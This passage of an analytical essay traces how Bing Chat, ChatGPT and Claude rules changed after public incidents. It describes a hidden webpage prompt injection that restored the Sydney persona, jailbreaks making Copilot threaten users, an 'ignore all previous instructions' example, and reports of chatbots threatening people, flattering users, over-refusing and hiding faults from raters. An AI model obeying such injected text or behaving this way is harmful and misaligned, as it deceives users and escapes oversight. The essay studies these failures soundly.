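Users could still bring back the persona they knew as Sydney. In the spring of 2023, Cristiano Giardina made a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which contained a message hidden from visitors. If someone opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser and started Bing in the sidebar, the model read the page, including the hidden message, which overrode the system prompt and restored the persona. The turn limit did not prevent this because the model received the instructions before the conversation began.

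In February 2024, similar tricks drew attention again when users published prompts that made the chatbot, now renamed Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. In one version, it called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship. Microsoft said that users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". If that was true, the chatbot had improved since its exchange with Curious_Evolver, who had only asked where a film was showing.

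Microsoft then gradually withdrew the modes. In May 2024, a user asked on a Microsoft support forum where Creative and Precise had gone (*Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"*, 2024). In July, a post on another Microsoft forum quoted an explanation that Copilot should choose the model so that users don't have to.

Paying subscribers kept access to the older models a little longer. On 7 August 2024 a subscriber complained in a forum post that the controls for choosing GPT-4 had been missing for days (ejihnen, 2024, *Toggles for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in Copilot Pro completely disappeared*). Another replied that they had subscribed for the old Creative model. Some users believed that this was the last available version of the model behind Sydney, and one of them dated its removal to 6 August. Microsoft said it removed the selector for simplicity, and there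 is no sign that it acted because of the persona.

Four days before that date, a Twitter user known as xlr8harder had shown that another company's model could imitate Sydney. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Meta had not fine-tuned as an assistant, produced a rant about Kevin Roose. Later that month, Roose wrote that chatbots had come to treat him as a threat because of his reporting on Sydney. The most likely explanation is that articles and transcripts from February 2023 had become part of the internet text that companies use to train new models.

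## From private instructions to published, revised documents

In February 2023, while Microsoft dealt with Bing Chat's outbursts, OpenAI faced complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reported that the chatbot had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes", on the grounds that it did not produce partisan content, but had described Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, called the matter "a serious concern". The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* listed other examples that right-wing news outlets had used, including ChatGPT's refusal to write an argument for using more fossil fuels.

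OpenAI responded on 16 February with its post on how AI systems should behave, and alongside it published the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics. Until then, the public could not check whether a slanted answer broke OpenAI's rules.

### Rozado's political tests

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had been giving ChatGPT political questionnaires since its first week. These typically ask people whether they agree with a series of statements, then place each person on a political spectrum. Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" before the list of answers to push ChatGPT into taking a position. He described the first round in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, published in Reason, and the last in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023).

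| Round | ChatGPT version | Questionnaires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December 2022 | 30 November | 4 | All four left-leaning |
| Late December 2022 | 15 December | 4 | Two or three closer to the center |
| After 9 January 2023 | 9 January, except for one questionnaire | 15 | 14 left-leaning, one centrist |

After the second round, Rozado wrote in his newsletter that ChatGPT had moved toward the center on three of the four tests, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* reported, but in his later paper he put the number at two. When he wrote the newsletter, he suspected that OpenAI was correcting the chatbot's politics, but the only change mentioned in OpenAI's release note for the 15 December version was fewer refusals.

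The third round made a correction look less likely. Its 15 questionnaires included the original four, and all four again gave a left-leaning result. For one of them, Rozado reused answers from the 15 December version because the January version refused some of the questions. He saw only mild variation when he repeated tests, but OpenAI's usage limits kept him from repeating them on a large scale, so the December shift could have been chance. The January result is stronger, although 15 questionnaires on similar issues are not 15 independent measurements. Researchers in Munich and Hamburg, who gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, also found a left-leaning tendency.

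In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected to forced-choice questionnaires because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and the format changes how it behaves. They were criticizing a study later than Rozado's, which had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT, but the objection also applies to Rozado's method. When they asked for ChatGPT's opinions on the study's 62 questions without listing any options, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84% of them and answered 8% directly. GPT-3.5, the model available to free users, declined 53% and answered 39% directly. When they made the models choose from a list, both answered about 80% directly.

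The format multiplied GPT-4's direct answers by ten but only doubled GPT-3.5's. The objection is therefore weaker for GPT-3.5, the free version, which often gave opinions without pressure. Rozado had tested an earlier version of GPT-3.5. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that ChatGPT should not express personal opinions and that GPT-3.5 fell well short of this.

Forced-choice questions can reveal which way a model leans, but not how often that leaning affects someone who wants help with an essay. Measuring that would require data on real conversations, which outside researchers didn't have. Rozado acknowledged that political questionnaires may be unreliable, and he combined them with three other methods in the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*.

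Rozado suggested that the bias might come from left-leaning internet text used in pre-training, unrepresentative reviewers, or a slant in the reviewers' instructions. The published excerpt gave outsiders some evidence about the instructions.

### What the guidelines said about politics

OpenAI told its reviewers not to let the chatbot side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. On a controversial topic, the chatbot was supposed to offer to describe the views of some people and movements. Where possible, it was also supposed to break a politically loaded question into simpler questions of fact.

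If a user asked for an argument for something, the chatbot was generally supposed to write it unless the request was inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined such requests as those promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorist attacks. The chatbot could describe arguments that historical figures had made for these things, but could not argue for them in its own voice.

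This rule still requires political judgment. If a student asks for an argument in favor of communism, one reviewer might treat it as an ordinary political philosophy, while another might apply the exception because millions died under communist governments. Both could believe they were following the rule impartially.

The rules also left the complaint about the Trump poem partly unresolved. A reviewer could reward a flattering poem because the user had asked for one and it was not dangerous, or reward a refusal because the chatbot should not side with a politician. Either choice might be defensible, but reviewers would have to treat a request for a poem about Biden the same way.

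OpenAI said that if a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should "comply and provide this argument without qualifiers". ChatGPT's reported refusal to write that argument therefore broke OpenAI's rule.

It is less clear from the published text whether OpenAI wrote the rule before or after the refusal. The excerpt is dated July 2022, at least four months before ChatGPT's launch. But Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December, based on what it learned from the launch. OpenAI did not identify the changes. If the fossil-fuel example was already there in July, OpenAI had anticipated the request and the model had learned the rule badly. If OpenAI added the example in December, a public complaint may have prompted it to write a missing rule.

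Boucher, a blogger, tried the example the day after OpenAI published the excerpt. ChatGPT gave arguments for fossil fuels, but first said that it could not take a position and then warned about pollution, climate change and health. In his test, it no longer refused, but it still broke the instruction about qualifiers. Boucher also objected that the July 2022 date made the document nearly useless as a description of current policy, and asked for the latest version.

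His test was only possible because OpenAI had published the rule. Without it, the warnings could have passed for company policy.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI wrote that any political biases that emerged from its training process were "bugs, not features". In the same post, it promised several changes:

- clearer instructions to reviewers about bias;
- research to reduce bias in ChatGPT's default answers;
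- an upgrade that would let users customize the chatbot's behavior within limits;
- more public input into the default behavior and the limits;
- combined demographic information about its reviewers, provided it could protect their privacy.

The effect of the clearer instructions is hard to check. According to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, ChatGPT still wrote a poem about Biden but refused to write one about Trump in mid-April 2023, two months after the promise. In early May it agreed to write the Trump poem. OpenAI may have retrained the model under new instructions in between, or the answer may have varied by chance.

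OpenAI introduced custom instructions in July 2023, five months after promising more customization. Users could write down their preferences once, and ChatGPT would apply them in later conversations. In January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a more ambitious version, in which a user would write a few pages about their values and the system would act accordingly.

With custom instructions, OpenAI no longer had to find one tone or political stance that suited everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a user who disliked opposing opinions could tell ChatGPT to always answer as a Republican or a Democrat, but added that the chatbot might then reinforce what the user already believed. OpenAI had warned in February that too much customization could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

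OpenAI had also said that some limits would always remain. In its October 2025 rules, it said that customization in its own products should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, except for local adjustments required by law.

OpenAI took its first major step on public input on 25 May 2023, when its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The grants were for experiments in letting a representative group of people discuss and decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. Applicants could choose from a list of questions, such as how an assistant should respond when asked about public figures' viewpoints and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes.

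These questions were similar to the complaints from that winter, but the grant program could not settle them. OpenAI said the results were not meant to be binding, at least for the time being, and that finding better methods of reaching answers mattered more than the specific answers. The grants fulfilled a promise to experiment with public input, but they did not give the public control over any rule.

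In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The company said their comments had directly informed some of its changes, but admitted that the group did not yet represent broad perspectives.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, a rival AI company, also published rules in 2023. In May it released the principles that it used to train its chatbot, Claude, and called them a constitution. Human reviewers applied OpenAI's guidelines, but in Anthropic's method, which it calls constitutional AI, a model applies the written principles itself, in two stages:

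1. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human rankings in reinforcement learning, at least for harmlessness.

This lets a developer test the wording of a rule more directly. The developer can change a sentence and run the process again without first explaining the change to a team of reviewers. The model can still misread the sentence or apply it too broadly.

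Anthropic encountered that problem in its own trial runs, where some models trained on the principles became preachy and judgmental. It then added principles to encourage more measured responses. ChatGPT's unwanted warnings about fossil fuels were a similar fault, but Anthropic attributed its revision to what it had seen during development, not to a public incident. This is the company's own account, and it did not publish measurements of the models' preachiness before and after the change.

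Anthropic later used its constitution to train Claude for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, as well as to prevent harm, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules. In 2026 the company released a much longer constitution and said that parts of it would probably look mistaken in retrospect and that it intended to revise them as its understanding improved.

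### How the Model Spec differs from reviewer guidelines

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024, almost 15 months after the excerpt. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the draft combined existing internal documents with newer research and expert advice. The company invited public comments for two weeks.

| | Reviewer guidelines, as published in 2023 | Model Spec |
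|---|---|---|
| Readers | People rating and writing answers for training | OpenAI's staff and trainers, developers, users and policymakers |
| Structure | Categories of content, with lists of what to do and avoid | Objectives, rules and defaults, later arranged by levels of authority |
| Conflicts | No general order of priority in the excerpt | Instructions with higher authority take precedence |
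| Versions | One excerpt, with the December changes unmarked | Dated editions, with an archive from February 2025 |

The first draft of the Model Spec contained three broad objectives, six rules and ten defaults. Developers and users could override the defaults but not the rules, which covered matters such as privacy and dangerous information. OpenAI explained that fixed rules did not suit many conflicts and gave controversial topics as an example. The 2022 guidelines had required reviewers to keep the chatbot from taking sides. The Model Spec made "Assume an objective point of view" a default, so a developer could build a debating program that argued for one side.

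OpenAI later protected objectivity more strongly. In its March 2026 article on the Model Spec, the company said that the model can adjust its tone to fit the context, but a user must explicitly ask for a different factual stance. OpenAI also promised not to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The 2023 excerpt could not dispel suspicion of such instructions because it covered only what OpenAI told its reviewers.

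In *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomed the first draft of the Model Spec because it would help outsiders distinguish intended behavior from the side effects of training. Boucher had been able to do this for one example, and the Model Spec let anyone do it for many more.

Such checks are limited because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so a model may not yet be trained to follow a new rule. The document also leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so OpenAI still has private instructions.

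The second edition, published on 12 February 2025, ran to 63 pages, up from about 10, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. OpenAI put the text in the public domain and set up a public archive that holds every edition from the second onward, along with test prompts linked to particular passages. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a larger set of tests for the whole document. OpenAI believed the results showed real improvement from older models to newer ones, but acknowledged that judging the older models by rules written after their training had slightly distorted them.

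### The chain of command across editions

One of the six rules in the first draft, "Follow the chain of command", determined whose instructions the model should follow when they conflicted. OpenAI illustrated it with a developer who had set up the model as a math tutor and told it to give hints instead of solutions. A student then told the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The ideal response was still a hint, because the developer's instruction outranked the student's.

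In February 2023, users had got Bing Chat to break its confidentiality rule with almost the same words as those in the example. The example therefore covers a known type of attack, but OpenAI did not say that the Bing incident or any other had inspired it.

In the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, the chain of command was one of several rules that ranked above developers and users. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that in the second edition the chain of command contained all the other rules and had five levels: platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Mowshowitz considered the levels much clearer, but noted that whoever had platform authority could now change the other rules.

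On 12 September 2025, OpenAI replaced the platform level of its instruction hierarchy with a root level that ranked above system. Platform and system instructions had previously had equal authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the new order as root, system, developer, user and guideline.

Suppose a hidden system message in one of OpenAI's products told the model to ignore a prohibition on weapons instructions. When both had equal authority, the order of levels alone did not settle which the model should follow. If the prohibition is at root level, it now overrides the system message in every conversation. This partly answers Mowshowitz's concern, although OpenAI can still rewrite the rule in a new edition. OpenAI, however, said it made the update because its models were increasingly acting on users' behalf as well as chatting with them.

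A month and a half later, OpenAI clarified how the order applies to text from a tool, such as a search engine. The model may sometimes treat that text as carrying authority if doing so fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, an assistant repairing a program might follow a note in the program's files about how to test it, but it should not obey a hidden command on a web page to send the user's files to a stranger.

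### Tracing changes to incidents

The table below lists the first two editions and four later updates, with the reasons that OpenAI gave for them.

| Date | Main changes | OpenAI's stated reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft | Public understanding and discussion |
| 12 February 2025 | Longer text; rules placed within the chain of command | Experience with the first draft; pilot studies |
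| 12 September 2025 | Root level; principles for models that take actions; safe completions | New products and uses; public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance; authority of tool outputs | Users' well-being; clearer handling of instructions |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' developmental needs |
| 18 August 2026 | False premises; models' limits; relationships with teenagers; outdated guidance removed | Greater clarity; newer models |

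OpenAI did not name a specific incident in its release notes for any of the last four updates. In its March 2026 article, it listed public feedback, problems found during development, policy changes and new products as the usual reasons for revising the Model Spec. Public incidents fall under public feedback and can also lead to policy changes, so an edit may be related to an incident even if OpenAI did not name one.

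Some edits had clear causes other than incidents. In the first draft, the ideal response to a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting was "I can't help with that." In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this style of refusal with safe completions, the method that Yuan and colleagues had developed and tested. After releasing ChatGPT Agent, a product that takes actions, OpenAI added principles for models that do this. In August 2026 it removed some guidance because it was written for older models. For example, OpenAI had told models to show their work on difficult calculations, but newer ones learned to do this in training.

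OpenAI said ChatGPT's launch led it to change its reviewer guidelines in the winter of 2022 to 2023, so those changes are easier to connect to public use than changes to the Model Spec. But it did not publish the old and new wording side by side, so nobody outside the company could see which complaint had changed which sentence. Readers can compare editions of the Model Spec, but they usually have to guess what prompted a change.

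OpenAI's treatment of false beliefs is one example. The first draft contained the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the model would ideally reply that everyone was entitled to their own beliefs and that it was not there to persuade the user. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it was unsure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Its note on the change does not mention readers' comments or the sycophancy incident of 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users, though both may have contributed.

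## Did the incidents make specification open-ended?

A specification is open-ended if it can never be finished, however carefully people work on it. The incidents with ChatGPT and Bing Chat support calling their specifications open-ended only if public use revealed rules that nobody could have written before the release, and only if such discoveries keep coming. If a company finds forty missing rules in a product's first year and none in its fifth, the specification took a long time to finish but was not open-ended.

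A serious incident can still fail the first condition. When a chatbot writes malware against its developer's instructions, the developer learns that the model needs more training but nothing about what the rule should be. Almost any rule looks obvious after someone has seen the harm it would have prevented, so a more practical test is whether anyone had written the rule or warned about the problem before the incident. An earlier warning shows that people could have foreseen the problem. The lack of one is weaker evidence that they couldn't have, because companies keep most of their planning private.

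### What the companies said they could not foresee

OpenAI had said that it could not predict every input, and in February 2023 it described its work with reviewers as "not one-and-done". In its later post on AI safety, OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the beneficial uses or abuses of its technology.

Microsoft's executives went further. Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that Roose's conversation with Bing Chat had brought out things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin said that his team had only recently found the drift in long conversations, so it had to "iterate together with real users, not in the lab". In a story by NPR, the American public radio network, Mehdi said that Microsoft did not regret the release,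 because only tests with customers reveal such scenarios.

All of them were explaining faults in their own products, and it suited them to say that no test would have caught those faults. Their statements also prove less than they seem to, because a rule written in advance can cover a situation nobody predicted. A driver at an unfamiliar crossing still knows to stop at a red light, though nobody had that crossing in mind when writing the rule. Scott was talking about discovering a failure, which is different from writing a rule against it. Microsoft could have written "do not tell users to leave their spouses" without any laboratory testing, though it may never have occurred to anyone that a search engine needed the rule.

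Microsoft made a better argument in its post on the first week of testing. It asked users to report faults and also to say "what your preferences are for how the product should behave". It had just learned that people were using Bing Chat for entertainment. A company that thinks it is building a search engine will write rules for one. If people use the product as a companion or a game, some of those rules are wrong, and more testing against them would not reveal that.

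### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, gave a theoretical reason to expect gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist and Gillian Hadfield a scholar of law and economics. They compared a developer and an AI system to an employer and a worker. The ideal agreement between employer and worker is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every possible situation. If $R(s,a)$ is the value people place on action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tilde R(s,a)$ is the reward the contract gives for it, a perfectly aligned contract would satisfy

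$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Real contracts satisfy this only in the situations their drafters thought about. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. OpenAI left the same kind of gap when it rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The program scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

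Thirty yes-or-no facts about a conversation, such as whether the user is a child or whether the request concerns fiction, can combine in more than a billion ways. A general rule covers many of these combinations at once, but whoever writes it still has to guess which ones need an exception.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield listed several reasons people leave contracts incomplete and matched them with reasons developers specify rewards badly. The first two columns below summarize part of their comparison, and the third applies it to the chatbots.

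| Why a contract has gaps | Parallel in AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers cannot either | People using Bing Chat for entertainment |
| More drafting would cost too much | More design work would cost too much | A few broad categories in OpenAI's guidelines |
| A court could not verify the term | No known training method can teach it | A ban on false statements, since RLHF has no source of truth |
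| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Iterative deployment |
| A judge will fill the gap | A third party will fill the gap | OpenAI's grants for public input, though the results were not binding |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) later took up their comparison with contracts and described contracts between people as usually, if not necessarily, incomplete. But somebody could have filled a gap that exists only because drafting is expensive. Only circumstances that nobody could have thought of meet the strict condition for open-endedness. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also accepted that some misalignment comes from bad drafting, so their theory cannot establish which kind of gap a particular incident exposed.

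It also doesn't show that companies must fill the gaps in public. A designer can work out a fuller reward now or plan to renegotiate it when better information is available. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw this as a question of how risky it is to release a system when a delay could bring that information. Microsoft might have obtained much of it from a longer private trial of Bing Chat.

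Their account of how people cope with incomplete contracts raises a further difficulty for the open-ended view. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and she would feel bad about it. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot with the same contract but without that background would knock the vase over.

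A person hired to answer search questions would know, without a written rule, not to declare love to a customer. If a chatbot could infer such unwritten rules as reliably as a person does, its developer would have far fewer rules to write. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people expect one another to behave, so Bing's outbursts may have come less from a missing rule than from a failure to apply what the model had already learned. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not think a developer could simply install the right norms, because norms vary so much with the setting. In their example, a robot carrying boxes might knock over a vase. Nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, unless the vase was sacred to them.

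They also drew on research into workers with several tasks, which suggests why corrections may never end. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers spend more time preparing students for tests and less time teaching skills that the tests don't measure. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, the model may also refuse harmless ones. Correcting one fault can therefore create another, even if users do nothing new.

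### Old rules, rushed tests and fixed principles

Many of the worst examples arguably came from failures to teach rules that the companies had already specified. OpenAI had warned at launch that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse, and jailbreaks confirmed this. When Bing began to insult people, Microsoft's leaked prompt already required it to keep a positive tone.

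The objection works well for threats and malware. It was clear before Bing Chat's reply to von Hagen that a search engine should not threaten its users. The objection works less well for refusals, because a ban on helping with crime does not settle how much a chatbot should tell a novelist about burglary. OpenAI found while training GPT-4 that its instructions to labelers left some cases underspecified, and in 2025 it replaced its policy on such requests. In these cases, OpenAI discovered that the rule was incomplete by trying to train a model on it. But it learned much of this from training with paid labelers, without needing a public incident.

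Another criticism is that the companies could have foreseen the failures and tested too little. The complaint from India and OpenAI's warning to Microsoft both came before Bing Chat's launch. According to Mollman, the Indian user wrote that Sydney had become rude after being compared to a robot named Sofia. Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but a Microsoft spokesperson said lessons from the Indian tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing.

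In 2016, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and quickly withdrawn it when it began answering users with racist and sexist messages. Scott said in February 2023 that Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems so that it would not repeat the mistake. Microsoft therefore had strong reason to test whether later chatbots would become abusive in public.

The best defense of the companies is that a tester can know about a kind of failure and still miss the instance that matters. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. In 10,000 test conversations, the chance of seeing it even once is

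$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

A public service with a million conversations a day would produce the fault about ten times a day. Specialists who look for a fault will find it more often than this, so the calculation applies mainly to faults nobody is looking for. It also supports larger trials rather than endless ones. A trial helps only if somebody reads the complaints. Mollman quotes Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the Indian complaint, as saying that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on.

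One leaked rule shows how hard it is to judge what a company could have foreseen. In the excerpt that Willison (2023) posted on 9 February, Microsoft barred Sydney from writing jokes, poems, stories or similar content for influential politicians, activists and heads of state. Applied consistently to ChatGPT, that rule would have avoided the complaint about its poems, because it would have written one for neither Trump nor Biden. Microsoft had written the rule before it opened Bing Chat to the public. But ChatGPT had been public for ten weeks by then, and Microsoft may have learned from OpenAI's trouble. If so, Microsoft could write the rule without unusual foresight, but only after ChatGPT's users had exposed the problem.

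The third objection is that the broad principles hardly changed. In 2022 OpenAI already wanted its chatbot to be helpful, to avoid assisting with crimes and to stay out of partisan politics, and it still wanted those things when it published the Model Spec. The companies may have been adjusting details while the specification itself stayed stable.

The details of a rule determine what users get. Two companies can both forbid help with crime, yet one may refuse to discuss lock-picking while the other explains it in general terms. Some changes also affected the principles behind the rules. When OpenAI adopted safe completions, it moved from mainly judging the request to judging the answer. And when it published the first Model Spec, it said it was unsure how far a model should go in correcting a user's false beliefs, which is a question of principle.

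The remaining disagreement is over whether a model can work out the details from stable principles, as the worker does with the vase. If it can, the developer can eventually stop adding rules. The answer depends on how good the model's judgment is, so it may change as models improve. OpenAI has already deleted some guidance that newer models no longer needed.

### Sorting the changes of 2022 and 2023

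The changes are better evidence than the companies' general statements. A *new rule* changes what the developer wants from the system. *Better training* makes the system follow an existing rule more closely. A *limit on use* restricts the product without defining how the system should behave, and a *relaxed rule* permits something the developer had prohibited. The table sorts six of the main changes into these four types.

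| Date | Change | Most likely kind | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | ChatGPT refuses less | Better training | Relaxed rule |
| 16 February 2023 | OpenAI promises clearer reviewer instructions | New rule | Better training |
| 17 February 2023 | Bing Chat gets turn limits | Limit on use | None |
| Late February 2023 | Bing stops discussing its feelings and, reportedly, sentience | New rule | Limit on use |
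| March 2023 | Bing users choose among chat modes | Relaxed rule | New rule |
| 3 July 2023 | OpenAI withdraws browsing | Limit on use | New rule |

The drop in refusals in December probably came from better training, because OpenAI had named excessive caution as a fault at launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update and new embedding model* (2022) also suggested that OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the model on feedback from the public test. But OpenAI also revised its reviewer guidelines that month, and if it told reviewers to accept answers they had been rejecting, it relaxed a rule. In the release notes reprinted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023), OpenAI credited users' feedback for January's new button to stop an answer, but gave no reason for the December drop in refusals.

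It is even harder to tell whether the promise of clearer instructions meant clarifying old rules or adding new ones. Suppose OpenAI had told reviewers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics, then added that this applied to insulting jokes about politicians. OpenAI could call that a clarification, but it would be a new rule in practice for a reviewer who had been rewarding such jokes, and for the model trained on that reviewer's ratings. The answer depends on how reviewers had understood the original instruction, which OpenAI did not publish.

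Bing's refusal to discuss sentience is the clearest new rule, since nothing like it appeared in the instructions that leaked in early February. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, stopping Bing from talking about itself had a purpose, because users could mistake emotionally manipulative answers for early signs of sentience. Roose's conversation had clearly shown that danger. But somebody could have written the rule earlier, since ChatGPT's reviewers were already rewarding answers in which it acknowledged being a language model months before Bing declared its love to a user.

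The restriction soon conflicted with Bing's suggested follow-up questions. A Bloomberg reporter, whose account appeared in the South China Morning Post, thanked Bing for being cheerful. Bing then suggested several questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked on that one, Bing ended the conversation. The reporter asked whether they had said something wrong, and Bing returned several blank replies. Reviewing either the restriction or the suggestion feature alone would not have revealed the conflict.

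Chat modes fit none of the categories neatly. Microsoft relaxed the demand for accuracy in Creative mode and tightened it in Precise mode. It said its goal was to let users decide which type of chat behavior met their needs. Microsoft gave users this choice because it had discovered that they wanted different things from the same chatbot. The modes are therefore some of the better evidence that Microsoft learned something about its specification from public use. However, in January, before Bing Chat came out, Altman had already described letting users set a chatbot's values.

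OpenAI presented the withdrawal of browsing as a success for its method. It explained on Twitter that it wanted to "do right by content owners", according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* (2023). It also thanked subscribers for their feedback and said, "This is why we started with a beta". The beta revealed the fault, but a newspaper publisher would probably have thought of paywalls if OpenAI had asked about the feature beforehand. If OpenAI had no rule on copying whole pages, it could have written one by consulting content owners.

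Only two of the six changes were probably new rules, or four if we generously include browsing and the chat modes. None of the four clearly meets the strict condition, because somebody had already raised the problem or could easily have done so. The unexpected use of Bing for entertainment comes closest. However, six prominent changes are not a representative sample, and OpenAI and Microsoft made others that they never announced.

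### Faults that nobody sees

These changes also followed faults that somebody had noticed. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, explained why that matters in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, he wrote, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. This fails if they cannot see what is wrong. It also fails if the first serious mistake leaves no chance for a second attempt, which Wentworth feared could happen if an AI system's abilities suddenly jumped.

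The incidents of 2022 and 2023 were easy to correct because users posted the faults within hours, the harm was limited, and the companies could cap chat length or replace the model. Their success is weak evidence that the same method would work for failures that emerge more slowly or are more dangerous.

Wentworth compared RLHF to an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also learn to let the software fail silently. Similarly, a model trained on human ratings learns to avoid the faults that raters notice but may keep or learn the ones they overlook, as when the reviewer prefers a biography with an invented prize. Wentworth considered this a reason to reject RLHF, because RLHF makes the remaining problems harder to see.

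He also described problems that testers miss because they do not know what to look for, or because the harm appears too late. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but ordinary laboratory tests would not have shown what decades of exposure did to people. A chatbot that slowly makes its users more dependent or more certain of false beliefs might likewise pass every test and please most of them.

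If Wentworth is right, counting incidents underestimates how much of a specification is missing. A year with few incidents could mean that the rules are nearly complete, or that people don't recognize the remaining faults. He thought trial and error particularly unsuited to finding out what people want. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test will show whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

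One commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had treated iteration as either working or failing, when RLHF can fix some problems while hiding others, and the balance might be good enough. Wentworth replied that he thought such middle cases were rare. Companies already fix the faults their customers complain about, so he expected extra research on RLHF to matter only if the outcome was very close. The commenter's description fits ChatGPT and Bing Chat better, since the same kind of training reduced harmful answers and encouraged confident errors.

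Writing everything down beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. In *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, Beren (2022) argued that errors creep into any long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against experience. On that view, the practical aim is to make faults visible and reversible so that iteration can work. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply, considered whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully, but it called an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail.

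### Changes in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI was still correcting ChatGPT's behavior long after the first incidents. On 25 April 2025, it announced improvements to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Four days later, it reverted the most recent update because the updated model agreed with users too readily.

OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in February 2023, though as a risk of too much customization, so the April 2025 rollback belongs with failures of training and testing. OpenAI referred readers to a post about "what we missed with sycophancy". Sycophancy is also the kind of fault Wentworth had in mind, because people often like answers that agree with them, which makes it hard to detect from raters' scores.

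In early June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, that was meant to improve the length of its answers. It withdrew that version less than a week later, this time because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. A classifier can count such flags before anyone complains, but it might not detect excessive agreement, since a flattering answer may contain nothing prohibited. OpenAI did not add a new rule as a result of either this rollback or the earlier one.

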